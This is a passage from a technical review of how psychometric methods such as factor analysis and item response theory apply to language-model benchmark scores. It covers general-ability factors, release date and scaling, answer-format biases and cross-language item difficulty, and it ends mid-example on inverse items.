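Krakauer suggests that developers at first all built language models the same way, with larger systems and more data, and later specialised, for example in long step-by-step reasoning. He calls conclusions from such a small sample "provisional" and says that four language models can't confirm a second factor in the last period. The first component's 64 percent in that period is also weak evidence of any change, because with four language models whose scores on four tests were entirely unrelated, the first component would still explain about 60 percent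 of the variance on average. When he instead added language models to one pool in order of release, the first component stayed above 90 percent throughout.

He puts more weight on a fall from 92 to 77 percent on all five benchmarks between the two middle periods, each with seven language models. In his view, progress over time can't explain the fall, because the language models within a period appeared only months apart. But the earlier period lasted 13 months and the later one six, and progress can inflate the first component more over a longer period, as in the two-generation example. Scores near 100 percent could also contribute to the fall, because small differences between such scores are mostly noise, which lowers correlations.

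Krakauer also looked for specialisation beneath the general factor. After he subtracted the first component, seven of the ten correlations among the benchmarks' remainders were negative, and the average was −0.24. He takes this as a sign of trade-offs between skills in language models. But the five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the component, so each language model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero, which forces an average correlation of about −0.25 whatever the skills are. The pattern among the pairs is more informative. The remainders for MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.59, and those for GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, which suggests two clusters. Even so, the least related pair, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, did not show a trade-off. After Krakauer removed only the effect of date, their correlation was still 0.47, so language models that were good for their date on one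 tended to be good for their date on the other.

Krakauer's last piece of evidence is a "rotation" of the first component, meaning a change in how much each benchmark counts towards it. Adding one system, DeepSeek V3, rotated the component by 6.4 degrees, which he links to language models handing procedural work to outside tools. But a rotation this small leaves the benchmark weights almost unchanged (the cosine of the angle is 0.994). The benchmarks were also designed for language models working without tools, so the scores contain no direct evidence about tool use.

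A larger, newer sample gives a similar result for release date, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used results that Artificial Analysis had published by July 2026. Ninety-six configurations, each a language model at one setting for how long it reasons, had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and release date accounted for about half of the variance in scores on the largest factor. Removing the effect of date lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, but the 95 percent interval for the change ran from a fall of 32.7 percentage points to a rise of 5.3. Parallel analysis still supported one factor after this adjustment.

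The part of the general factor that either adjustment removes may still reflect real differences in ability. Newer language models have better training data and methods, and many of them are better at both reading and arithmetic. Adjusting for date is like adjusting for age in a study of schoolchildren. It shows whether children of the same age differ in general ability, but it doesn't change the fact that older children know more.

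### Size and training compute

Developers can predict much of a language model's performance from the resources they put into training it. The formulas for doing so are called scaling laws. A common form, which Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, take as their starting point, is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{s^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{t^{\beta}}$$

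$L$ is the error in predicting text, $s$ is the number of parameters and $t$ is the amount of training text. The other symbols are positive constants estimated from data. The error falls as $s$ or $t$ grows, but stays above $E$. Training compute, the total number of calculations, is roughly $6st$.

Kearns regards the dominant factor as a stand-in for model size. He argues that researchers who apply ordinary factor models to language models overlook scaling laws. People have no design specification, such as parameter count, that predicts their performance on most tests, so factor models for human tests don't include one. In his own ordinary factor analysis of BIG-Bench Hard, parameter count accounted for 47 percent of the variance in scores on the dominant factor.

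His alternative, the structured capabilities model, is a statistical model in which size affects capabilities and capabilities affect scores:

$$F_{mk} = w_k \log n_m + u_{mk}$$

$$B'_{mb} = \sum_k \lambda_{bk} F_{mk} + \varepsilon_{mb}$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of parameters in language model $m$, and $F_{mk}$ is its level on capability $k$. The weight $w_k$ measures how fast that capability grows with size. The term $u_{mk}$ is the part of $F_{mk}$ that size does not explain, so two language models of equal size can still differ in capability. $B'_{mb}$ is the score on section $b$ after the logistic conversion, $\lambda_{bk}$ is a loading, and $\varepsilon_{mb}$ is the error specific to that section. If $w_k$ is 0.5, for example, a tenfold increase in parameters raises the expected capability by about 1.15, because the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3.

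In his test on left-out sections, Kearns estimated capabilities from the other 18 sections each time. He used the lowest 80 percent of scores on the missing section to learn how it related to those capabilities, and then predicted the highest 20 percent. He compared the results with those from principal components and from size alone. The average squared errors, on the converted scale, were:

| Basis of prediction | Average squared error |
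|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 |
| Principal components | 1.47 |
| Size alone | 3.56 |

The structured capabilities' advantage over principal components could be due to chance (p = 0.637), and about 70 percent of it comes from one section, a set of puzzles about the order of events. Even a clearer advantage could not have been attributed to the inclusion of size, because the principal components came from ordinary percentage scores and the structured capabilities came from converted ones.

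Size alone predicted scores with a larger error than the structured capabilities model did on all 19 sections. A language model's scores on other sections therefore contain information about it that its parameter count does not, which is evidence against the common dimension being only size. The sections also remained correlated after Kearns subtracted the score that size predicted for each one. Their average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about as high as the average between cognitive tests in people.

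Parameter count is an incomplete measure of resources, since two language models of the same size can train on very different amounts of text. Zhu had estimates of training compute for 58 language models. In this group, removing release date lowered the largest factor's share by 16.5 percentage points, while removing both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3. The second drop can be smaller because the share rises when the smaller factors shrink faster than the largest one. The change in share is therefore a poor measure of how much common variance an adjustment has removed.

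### Training data, benchmark preparation and near copies

Overlapping training data can produce correlations between scores on different tests if some language models have learned more of that data than others. A model trained on more of the web has probably seen more history, law and computer code, and will do better on tests of all three even if the subjects have nothing else in common. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (2025) proposes studying this with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a given text. A model's perplexities across many kinds of text indirectly show what it has learned from, so researchers can compare which texts matter for success on each benchmark.

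Developers also choose what to train for, and they know which benchmarks their customers and rivals look at. A developer with the money to prepare for one popular benchmark can usually prepare for several, so scores would rise together even if the preparation for each were separate. If this explains the correlations, they should be weaker on new or unpublished tests. Zhu cites a check on a related index, where removing benchmarks flagged for contamination barely changed the ranking of language models (rank correlation 0.998). This is only mild evidence against the explanation, because removing a few benchmarks from a strongly correlated set rarely changes the ranking, whatever causes the correlations.

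Scoring can also add to the correlations among benchmarks. Some benchmarks use another language model to judge the answers, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) raises the possibility that part of the correlation among such benchmarks comes from the judge they share. If the judge gives higher scores to a certain style, a language model that writes in that style will score higher on all the benchmarks that use that judge.

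The near copies on public leaderboards cause a different problem. Many were made by fine-tuning (further training) the same published base model, and they share most of their strengths and weaknesses.

Suppose ten base models each have 100 nearly identical fine-tuned versions, and two tests correlate at 0.3 across the resulting 1,000 rows. If the rows were independent, the 95 percent interval for the correlation would run from 0.24 to 0.36. With only ten independent cases, it runs from about −0.4 to 0.8. The copies don't change the correlation here, but they make a chance result look certain. Parallel analysis also assumes that the 1,000 rows are independent, so it may count chance patterns among the ten base models as real factors. Kearns removed only language models with incomplete results from his sample of 4,395, so near copies could account for some of his five factors.

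If one base model has far more fine-tuned versions than the others, the correlations will also mostly reflect differences among its versions. It is hard to predict whether this would raise or lower the largest factor's share. When Zhu kept one row per language model instead of one per configuration, the table shrank only from 96 rows to 89, but the largest factor's share rose from 74.5 to 90.2 percent.

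One remedy is to build the family relationships into the analysis. Cai and colleagues treat a language model's abilities as the sum of a part common to its family and a part that depends on its size and training text:

$$\theta_m = \alpha_{f} + \beta^{\mathsf T} x_m$$

Here, $\theta_m$ is the list of abilities of language model $m$, $\alpha_f$ is the contribution of its family $f$, $x_m$ contains its size and amount of training text, and $\beta$ holds the weights that turn these resources into each ability. The family term represents similar designs, data sources and training methods. When this approach was applied to hundreds of language models and 12 benchmarks, patterns of growth varied between skills and families, and a single law for overall performance described them less well. Greater size can therefore raise most scores, but at different rates.

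### Spearman, Thomson and mutualism

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about what produces the general factor in people. Spearman proposed a common cause, a general capacity that varies between people and that every test draws on to some extent. He later described it as mental energy. If two tests each have a loading of 0.89 on that capacity and share nothing else, they correlate at about 0.8.

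Godfrey Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, showed that no such capacity is necessary. In the theory he developed from this result, the mind contains a great many small independent elements, or "bonds", and each test draws on a random sample of them. If test 1 uses a proportion $p_1$ of the bonds and test 2 a proportion $p_2$, the expected correlation is

$$r_{12} = \sqrt{p_1 p_2}$$

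If two tests each use a random 800 of 1,000 bonds, they will share about 640, and their correlation will be about 640/800 = 0.8. In general, the correlation is $\sqrt{p_1}\sqrt{p_2}$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the proportions of bonds the two tests use. This is a product of two loadings, as in Spearman's one-factor model, so factor analysis can't distinguish a single capacity from many overlapping elements.

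Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed mutualism, in which separate skills help one another to grow. Reading helps a child to learn mathematics, for example, and mathematics helps with the next science book. In the simplest version, two skills settle at the levels

$$x_1 = K_1 + M x_2 \qquad x_2 = K_2 + M x_1$$

$K_1$ and $K_2$ are the levels each skill would reach on its own, and $M$ is the strength of the help. If $K_1$ and $K_2$ are independent and vary equally from person to person, the final levels correlate at $2M/(1+M^2)$. The correlation is 0 when $M$ is 0 and 0.8 when $M$ is 0.5.

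These accounts and the two generations of language models all produce a correlation of 0.8 and a first component that explains 90 percent of the variance. To tell them apart, we need evidence about what happens when something changes.

If a common cause produces the general factor in language models, a change in the underlying capacity should move all scores in proportion to their loadings. A researcher might, for example, find a part of the system whose removal harms reading, arithmetic and programming in those proportions. The InstructGPT results fit this account poorly. The training that slightly raised one version's comprehension score also lowered its language-modelling score, so that training, at least, did not act through one capacity.

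Thomson's account predicts that benchmarks will correlate more strongly the more facts and small procedures they share. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found one general factor on a public leaderboard, but MMLU and GSM8K correlated beyond what that factor explained, which the paper attributes to the science and mathematics questions in MMLU. Shared facts and procedures would produce this result, but so would a common cause combined with a narrower mathematical skill.

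Mutualism predicts that correlations will start low and rise during training, as gains in one skill begin to help others. Researchers could test this by training many language models separately and saving copies of each at several stages. They could also add code to the training text and see whether the models get better at mathematics. An improvement would not by itself favour mutualism over Thomson's account, which also predicts one if code and mathematics use some of the same bonds. But if the proportions of bonds stay fixed, Thomson's account gives no reason to expect correlations to rise during training.

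Krakauer applies this dispute to language models by asking whether their general factor comes from a shared mechanism, such as the transformer design, or from shared data and the steady improvement of newer systems. The factor persists among models released at about the same time, which he takes as evidence that it is more than a statistical by-product. But those models still differed in size, training data and developer, so the result weakens the explanation based on release date without showing that a shared mechanism produces the factor.

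### Differences between language models and processes within one

A correct explanation of why language models differ may not describe how any one of them works. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden made this point about people in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003). A latent variable is a quantity, such as ability, that researchers infer from answers instead of observing directly. One latent variable can explain the differences between people's scores without operating inside each person. Showing that it does operate there requires evidence from within individuals, such as measurements of the same person over time.

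Across the pooled leaderboard of both generations, a language model that scores 1 point higher in reading scores 0.8 points higher in arithmetic on average. If a developer gives one of these models extra training in reading alone and raises that score by 1 point, its arithmetic score will not change, because the two skills are not connected within the model. The correlation of 0.8 comes entirely from the difference between generations.

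Language models can reach the same position on a factor in different ways. One may answer an algebra question by recalling a similar solution from its training text, while another works through the steps. If their total scores are equal, a factor analysis of those scores places them at the same point.

Researchers can study such questions more directly in language models than in people, because they can copy a model and change one thing at a time. They can already do a simple version of this with leaderboards that list the same model at several reasoning settings, by checking whether longer reasoning raises both its mathematics and reading scores.

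## Do one ability and one difficulty explain which items a language model gets right?

A benchmark score averages over hundreds or thousands of answers, so the peculiarities of a few items mostly cancel out. Predicting single answers is a harder test of a response model. If one ability per language model and one difficulty per item were enough, two language models of equal ability would have the same chance of success on each item, and their disagreements would be random. One ability per language model predicts single answers fairly well, but the disagreements follow patterns, some of which reflect the answer format more than any skill.

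### Six structures for one leaderboard

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 4,287 language models on Hugging Face's public leaderboard. The leaderboard's six benchmarks are BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, the hardest level of MATH, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), IFEval (which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions) and MuSR (puzzles that require combining many pieces of information). Because the benchmarks have more than 20,000 items in total, too many to analyse at once, Hardy and colleagues drew a small random sample of items from each benchmark, fitted six competing structures to it, and repeated the process 400 times.

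They used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the analyst states in advance which abilities each item depends on. The analysis then shows how closely the correlations implied by that structure match the observed ones. The averages over the item samples were:

| Structure | What success on an item depends on | RMSEA | CFI | Held-out AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | An ability for its benchmark, unrelated to the other five | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.95 |
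| One general factor | A single ability for all six benchmarks | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | An ability for its benchmark, which partly depends on a general one | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | An ability for its benchmark, correlated with the other five | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | A general ability and a separate one for its benchmark | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | The same, but the benchmark abilities may correlate | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

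RMSEA measures misfit, and researchers usually accept values up to about 0.06. The table uses the corrected RMSEA values because an earlier version of the paper had a transcription error. CFI is the comparative fit index, and its best value is 1. AUC is calculated on answers that the researchers kept out of the fitting. It is the chance that the structure gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher predicted probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

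Independent factors fit the correlations worst but predict held-out answers as well as any other structure. This is possible because a language model's other answers on a benchmark are enough to predict its next answer there, even if the structure is wrong about how the benchmarks relate to one another. High predictive accuracy therefore doesn't show that a structure is right. The single general factor reaches 0.90 with one number per language model instead of six or seven, so unidimensionality is a useful approximation for prediction. Part of that 0.90 may come from item difficulty alone, because knowing that an item is very hard is enough to predict most of the wrong answers to it.

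Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor structure. In the terms of item response theory, it is

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = a_{j0}\,\theta_{i0} + a_{jk}\,\theta_{ik} - b_j$$

The left side is the log odds of a correct answer, which is 0 when the chance is one half and rises as the chance rises. $\theta_{i0}$ is the general ability of language model $i$, and $\theta_{ik}$ is its ability specific to benchmark $k$, which contains item $j$. The two $a$ values measure how strongly the item depends on each ability, and a higher $b_j$ means a harder item. Suppose both $a$ values are 1 and $b_j$ is 0. A language model with a general ability of 1 and a specific ability of 0 has a 0.73 chance of answering correctly, and so does one with a general ability of 0 and a specific ability of 1. On a similar item from another benchmark, where both models have a specific ability of 0, the first still has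 a 0.73 chance, but the second has a 0.5 chance.

The bifactor structure fit better than every simpler one in every item sample, although with thousands of language models even a tiny improvement is statistically significant. Its CFI of 0.84 is below the usual cutoff for good fit, though Hardy and colleagues point out that analysts calibrated such cutoffs on far smaller samples.

The correlated bifactor structure fits better still, but Hardy and colleagues treat its low AUC as a sign of overfitting, meaning that it has fitted noise in the data. Overfitting doesn't explain the correlated factors' low AUC well. They fit as well as the hierarchical structure, so the two must imply very similar correlations, yet the correlated factors have an AUC of 0.73, and only 0.55 in the median item sample, while the hierarchical structure has 0.94. Problems in computing the ability scores would explain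 this gap at least as well as overfitting, so the result is weak evidence against correlated abilities.

The benchmark-specific abilities also differ in how reliably they were estimated. The general ability had a median reliability of 0.85, meaning about 85 percent of the variance in its estimated values was signal. The specific abilities for IFEval and MATH reached 0.68 and 0.62, while those for the other four benchmarks were between 0.25 and 0.29. With item samples this small, hardly any specific ability other than instruction-following and mathematics can be distinguished from general ability.

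Instruction-following also varies with different model characteristics than general ability does. Hardy and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of 1.05 in general ability but almost no change (−0.08) in the specific ability for IFEval. Using a chat template, a fixed format for conversation that often goes with training on instructions, was associated with a rise of 1.82 in the specific ability for IFEval and a slight fall (−0.22) in general ability. These comparisons are observational, but a single ability could not produce both results.

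### What the structures leave unexplained

An extra factor improves the fit somewhat even if it represents nothing real. To measure this effect, Hardy and colleagues shuffled the items among the benchmarks, keeping the number of items in each the same, and refitted the structures. The CFI of the bifactor structure fell from 0.84 to about 0.80, still above the 0.76 of a single general factor. So a little under half of the bifactor structure's advantage does not depend on which benchmark an item belongs to. Items must have something else in common that cuts across the benchmarks.

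A test on pairs of items gave a similar result. The researchers estimated how strongly the answers to each pair were still correlated after accounting for the abilities. Local independence requires this correlation to be zero, but some remained under all six structures. The structures generally underestimated how closely items from different benchmarks were related, but overestimated it for items from MuSR and IFEval.

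Hardy and colleagues show mathematically how an unmeasured habit can add to the covariance between items. Suppose some language models follow the required answer format more consistently than others. If this habit has a variance of 1 and affects two items with weights 0.5 and 0.6, it adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 to their covariance, even if one item is about chemistry and the other about grammar. Several hundred near copies of a model can have the same effect if they inherit the same two odd facts from their base model.

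Small correlations left after accounting for ability and difficulty matter because a benchmark has so many pairs of items. If each pair of 100 items has a leftover correlation of 0.02, the variance of the random error in the average score is 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98 times what an analyst would calculate by assuming local independence, and the standard error is 1.7 times as large.

Ranking language models by general ability gives much the same order as the leaderboard, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but only one model in the leaderboard's top 1 percent stayed in the top 1 percent. Hardy and colleagues take this as a sign that noise affects the top ranks most. Some of the change occurs because general ability leaves out the specific skills in following instructions and doing mathematics that the leaderboard counts.

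### Items that group by their correct answer

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, traced part of this leftover structure to something simple. They used 1,348 language models from the same leaderboard and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard. Their response model, the latent space item response model, adds one term to the Rasch model:

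$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \theta_i - b_j - \lVert z_i - w_j \rVert$$

Every language model has a position $z_i$ and every item has a position $w_j$ on a two-dimensional map. The last term is the distance between them. If ability exceeds difficulty by 2, a language model at a distance of 0.5 from the item has a 0.82 chance of success, while an equally able one at a distance of 2.5 has a 0.38 chance. The software finds the positions that best fit the answers, without any information about the items' content. Items end up close together if the same language models do unexpectedly well on them.

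In a task about following directions, the map grouped the 250 items by their correct answer, with the 145 "No" items in one cluster and the 105 "Yes" items in another. One might expect such a map to group items by subject or by the kind of reasoning they require.

To measure this across all tasks, Luo and colleagues took each item's ten nearest neighbours within its task and counted how many had the same correct answer. They rescaled the result so that 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Yes/No items scored 0.96, True/False items 0.89, Valid/Invalid items 0.70, and multiple-choice items with lettered options 0.37. Since about half of a Yes/No item's neighbours would match by chance, 0.96 means that about 98 percent of them matched.

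The raw answers show where the clusters come from. Web of Lies is a task about who is telling the truth, and three of the language models had these results on it:

| Language model | Right on 122 "Yes" items | Right on 128 "No" items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BgGPT | 122 | 0 | 122 |
| Hebrew-Gemma | 0 | 128 | 128 |
| calme | 111 | 118 | 229 |

BgGPT and Hebrew-Gemma have almost the same total, so a response model with one ability per language model gives them nearly the same chance of success on each item. But their results differ on all 250 items. BgGPT's results match answering "Yes" every time, and Hebrew-Gemma's match answering "No" every time. Local independence also fails, because among language models with totals near 125, success on one "No" item makes success on another more likely and success on a "Yes" item less likely.

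The letter of the correct option can have a similar effect. Two versions of the language model Mistral 7B, whose scores on the whole benchmark differ by only 17 correct answers, also did about equally well on a task about humorous misspellings of names (109 and 113 right out of 250). But one was about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A, and the other was about 35 points better when it was C.

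Such patterns may depend on how an evaluator determines the model's answer. Many evaluators compare the probabilities a language model assigns to the possible answers and count the most probable one as its choice, instead of having it write an answer. For a question about the largest planet, they can compare the probabilities of the words "Jupiter", "Saturn" and so on, or only those of the letters that label them. Luo and colleagues tested 18 language models on 2,399 items from four benchmarks in three ways, by comparing the words with no letters shown, the words with letters shown, and the letters themselves.

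Showing the letters made little difference and, if anything, slightly weakened the grouping by correct answer. With the same text shown to the language model, comparing the probabilities of the letters instead of the words strengthened the grouping by 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale (95 percent interval 0.04 to 0.09) without the weakest language model, and by 0.09 with it. So the scoring method contributes, but by much less than the 0.37 for lettered items in the main data. A letter is also shorter than most options, which itself changes the probabilities.

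When Luo and colleagues changed the options' letters but not their order, the language models chose the same option 57 percent of the time and the same letter 19 percent of the time. A bias toward certain letters can't explain most of these choices, but a bias toward certain positions could explain more of them, because each option stayed in the same position.

### Two language models 14 answers apart

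Luo and colleagues then gave each language model an extra term for each of 41 categories of correct answer, such as "Yes", "False" or "C", and estimated everything again. The grouping of Yes/No items on the map fell from 0.96 to 0.37. It fell to 0.11 when they used a separate term for each of the 123 combinations of task and answer. The version with 123 terms can be used to examine how much of a language model's score comes from doing well on items with particular answers.

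A version of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered 3,253 items correctly, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B answered 3,239. On 2,158 items, or 37 percent, exactly one of the two was right. This disagreement is not by itself strong evidence against a single ability, because two language models that each had an independent 75 percent chance on every item would disagree on 37.5 percent of them.

The tasks on which Phi and DeepSeek differ provide better evidence. Phi got 92 percent right on a task about adjective order and 22 percent on one about geometric shapes, while DeepSeek got 56 percent on both. With 250 items in each task, chance would seldom produce a gap of more than about 8 points between two equally able models.

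The response model with 41 answer terms ranked Phi 396th and DeepSeek 344th of 1,348 language models. When Luo and colleagues removed the answer terms from the scores and kept every other estimate the same, Phi dropped to 814th and DeepSeek rose to 97th. Most language models moved much less, and the median change was 61 places. With the 123 separate terms, the median change was 22 places.

The size of DeepSeek's move depends partly on the requirement that each language model's 41 answer terms add up to zero, however many items each category contains. Seventeen of the categories are numbers, all from one counting task with 250 items. DeepSeek's terms for those numbers average about +1.4, so its other 24 terms, which cover nearly all of the benchmark, must average about −1. Its average term over all items would therefore be about −0.9 even if it had no preference among "Yes", "No" and the letters.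 The reported value is −1.3, so most of DeepSeek's apparent handicap could come from this constraint.

The adjusted ranking also doesn't seem closer to any true order of ability. In the experiment with three scoring methods, the ranking from comparing letters correlated at 0.98 with the ranking from comparing words. After Luo and colleagues added terms for the letters and left those terms out of the scores, the correlation fell to 0.88. They conclude that an evaluator must first decide which way of answering matters, for example the one that users will encounter.

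The map still contains some information beyond these answer preferences. In a separate test with 100 language models, Luo and colleagues hid about a tenth of the answers and predicted them, first with a term for every combination of task and correct answer, and then with the map as well. Adding the map improved the predictions in all ten rounds, but only slightly. The typical probability assigned to what the language model did rose from about 70 to 72 percent.

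### Probabilities instead of right and wrong

An evaluator who has the probabilities of all the options can record more than whether the most probable one was right. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, used the probability of the correct option itself as the response. They combined such records with ordinary right-or-wrong records, covering 6,544 language models on MMLU, and fitted a separate two-parameter response model to each of its 57 subjects. The software minimises the sum, over all answers, of

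$$-\left[\,q_{ij}\log P_{ij} + (1-q_{ij})\log(1-P_{ij})\,\right]$$

$P_{ij}$ is the response model's predicted chance of success. $q_{ij}$ is 1 or 0 when the record is right-or-wrong, and can be any number between 0 and 1 when the record is a probability. The expression is smallest when $P_{ij}$ equals $q_{ij}$, so the same formula works for both kinds of record.

This assumes that right-or-wrong records and probability records measure the same thing on average, which isn't true of real language models. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 and each of three others 0.2 scores 0.4 by probability but 1 by its most probable answer. Takayama and Shimizu found that the right-or-wrong records tended to give higher abilities for the 22 language models that had both kinds. When they converted the probabilities into right or wrong answers, average accuracy came much closer to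 that in the right-or-wrong records. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the scoring, not from differences in how the two sources ran the test.

The subjects of MMLU differ greatly in how well their items measure a single ability:

| Subject | Items | Average discrimination | Items with zero discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school government and politics | 193 | 1.93 | 5 |
| High school psychology | 545 | 1.87 | 62 |
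| Abstract algebra | 100 | 0.17 | 46 |
| High school mathematics | 270 | 0.16 | 121 |

On a psychology item with the subject's average discrimination, a language model has a 17 percent chance of success if its ability is half a standard deviation below the item's difficulty, and an 83 percent chance if its ability is half a standard deviation above. In abstract algebra, the corresponding chances are 46 and 54 percent. Nearly half of the algebra items have zero discrimination, so they provide no information about ability. The response model doesn't allow negative discriminations, so these items may include some that stronger language models fail more often than weaker ones.

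A common check of unidimensionality compares the two largest eigenvalues of the item correlation matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance that one principal component accounts for, in units of one item's variance. If one ability dominates, the first eigenvalue should be many times larger than the second. For example, if 100 items all correlate with one another at 0.3, the first eigenvalue is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7 and every other one is 0.7, a ratio of 44. If the items instead form two groups of 50, with correlations of 0.3 within each group and 0.1 between groups, the first two eigenvalues are 20.7 and 10.7, and the ratio falls to 1.9.

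Takayama and Shimizu found a sharper drop after the first eigenvalue in high school psychology than in abstract algebra. This could mean that algebra requires several abilities and psychology only one, or that the algebra items barely measure anything. If 100 items depend on a single ability but correlate with each other at only 0.05, the first eigenvalue is about 6 times the second, and chance correlations in real data lower that ratio further. Given the discriminations in the table, weak items are at least as likely an explanation for algebra as a second ability.

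Scoring answers as right or wrong can also change the ratio without changing what the items measure. Suppose the probabilities of the correct option on two items correlate at close to 1 across language models. If 90 percent of the models choose the right answer on the first item and 50 percent on the second, the right-or-wrong scores can't correlate at more than 0.33. Items with similar pass rates can correlate more strongly, so easy items appear to group together, as do hard items. This can look like a second ability when there is only one. Hardy and colleagues avoided this problem by using tetrachoric correlations, which estimate how closely two items would correlate if their scores were not cut into right and wrong.

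Probabilities can mislead in the other direction. Two language models that choose the same options may differ in confidence, one giving its choices a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.4. If both are mostly right, the more confident model scores higher on nearly every item. Differences like this increase the first eigenvalue even though neither model is better at choosing answers.

Differences between families of language models also appear in the probabilities. In high school government and politics, language models with the same average probability did not all receive the same ability. Many models derived from Mistral formed a separate band in the plot of ability and average probability, so they must have spread their confidence over the items differently. The bands nearly disappeared when Takayama and Shimizu gave items with high discrimination more weight in the average. This doesn't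 show that the families answer alike, because, as they explain, the method calculates ability in a way that makes it agree with the weighted average.

### What a shared order of difficulty can hide

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) see much more agreement among language models. In *ZipBench*, they write that models with matched accuracy tend to give nearly identical responses when the items are ordered by difficulty. They use this as the intuition behind a proof about shrinking benchmarks.

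The method starts with six language models' answers to the full benchmark. It adds artificial test-takers, whose answers are majority votes among subsets of the six. It then describes each test-taker and each item with a short list of numbers that together predict the answers. Items with similar lists form a cluster, and one item from each cluster goes into the short benchmark, weighted by the cluster's share of all items. For MMLU, 446 of the 14,042 items gave scores within 1.7 percentage points of the full result on average, and a rank correlation of 0.99, for language models not used to build the short benchmark.

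Such accuracy doesn't require a common order of difficulty. A simple random sample of 446 items would estimate a score between 50 and 80 percent with an average error of about 1.5 to 1.9 points, whatever the pattern of answers. Huang and colleagues report smaller errors than with random samples across their benchmarks, but this improvement doesn't require a single order either, because their method allows each item several numbers instead of one difficulty.

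The statement about nearly identical responses can hold for averages without holding for single items. Suppose 500 items are sorted from easy to hard and split into five groups of 100, and two language models both get 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 items right in successive groups. Their accuracy curves are identical and fall steadily, but in the middle group each model could have solved exactly the 50 items that the other failed. Across all five groups, the models could disagree on anywhere from 0 to 260 items. If their successes within each group were independent, they would disagree on about 170 items, or 34 percent, which is close to the 37 percent for Phi and DeepSeek.

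A steadily falling curve is still evidence that language models share a coarse order of difficulty. A language model that found the hardest fifth of the items easier than the easiest fifth would not produce such a curve, though it would be surprising if language models shared no order at all. But if the analyst sorts the items by the same language models' answers, their average curve has to fall, because the items with the fewest right answers are placed last. In that case, only the curves of individual language models are evidence, preferably models whose answers were not used in the sorting.

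### The same items in other languages

Translation tests more directly whether an item keeps its difficulty. An arithmetic problem requires the same sum in Swahili as in English, so its difficulty rank should stay roughly the same if difficulty comes mainly from the mathematics. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages to 102 language models, and 400 MMLU questions in seven languages to 103 models. They estimated the item parameters separately for each language.

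They measured agreement among the languages with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 if all languages put the items in the same order. It has a simple relation to $\bar\rho$, the average rank correlation between pairs of languages:

$$W = \frac{1 + (m-1)\bar\rho}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of languages. If the orders are unrelated, $W$ is therefore about 0.09 for 11 languages and 0.14 for seven, rather than 0. Under the Rasch model, the difficulties of the mathematics problems had a $W$ of 0.54, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.50. For MMLU's subject areas, $W$ ranged from 0.51 to 0.66.

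The difficulty order of the mathematics problems was more similar between related languages. The German and Russian orders correlated at 0.72, while the French and Telugu orders correlated at only 0.19. On average, a problem's rank had a standard deviation of 48.5 places across the languages, compared with about 72 if the ranks were random. Some problems hardly moved, with a standard deviation below 3, and others moved by more than 90. The order of MMLU questions was more consistent for science and medicine than for other subjects.

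Discrimination was much less consistent across languages. For the mathematics problems, its $W$ was about 0.18, which corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.10. In the least consistent area of MMLU, $W$ was 0.13, no better than chance. Discriminations are hard to estimate from only about 100 language models, which could account for some of the disagreement. Dhar and colleagues checked this by fitting each half of the language models separately, and they report strong agreement between the halves within a language.

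If a language made every item equally harder, the items would keep their order of difficulty, so these shifts must come from particular items. Dhar and colleagues confirmed this with a test for differential item functioning. They used the quarter of the items with the most stable ranks to put each language on the same scale as English, then looked for other items that had become harder or easier than expected. Such an item may contain a Swahili word that many language models can't interpret, or the translator may have changed its meaning, making the official answer wrong.

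The instability also affects how researchers should shorten a benchmark. When Dhar and colleagues kept the half of the mathematics problems that were most informative under the Rasch model, the ranking of language models not used in the selection correlated at 0.97 with their ranking on the full set. Also using discrimination to select problems lowered the correlation to 0.95. On MMLU, selecting questions by the three-parameter response model's difficulties alone gave a correlation of 0.89. Adding discrimination lowered it to 0.78, and adding the guessing parameter lowered it to 0.69.

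## Why do stronger language models fail some items that weaker ones pass?

An inverse item is one that stronger test-takers fail more often than weaker ones, so it violates monotonicity. It has a negative discrimination in the two-parameter response model and a negative loading on the general factor in a factor analysis. In the response model, if the discrimination is −1 and the difficulty 0, a language model has a 0.73 chance of success at an ability of −1 and a 0.27 chance at an ability of 1. Many inverse items have a wrong answer key or a grading fault, but some have correct keys and still lead stronger language models to wrong answers.

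### How a wrong key produces the pattern

Suppose five language models take a test in which the correct answer to one multiple-choice item is B, but the key lists C:

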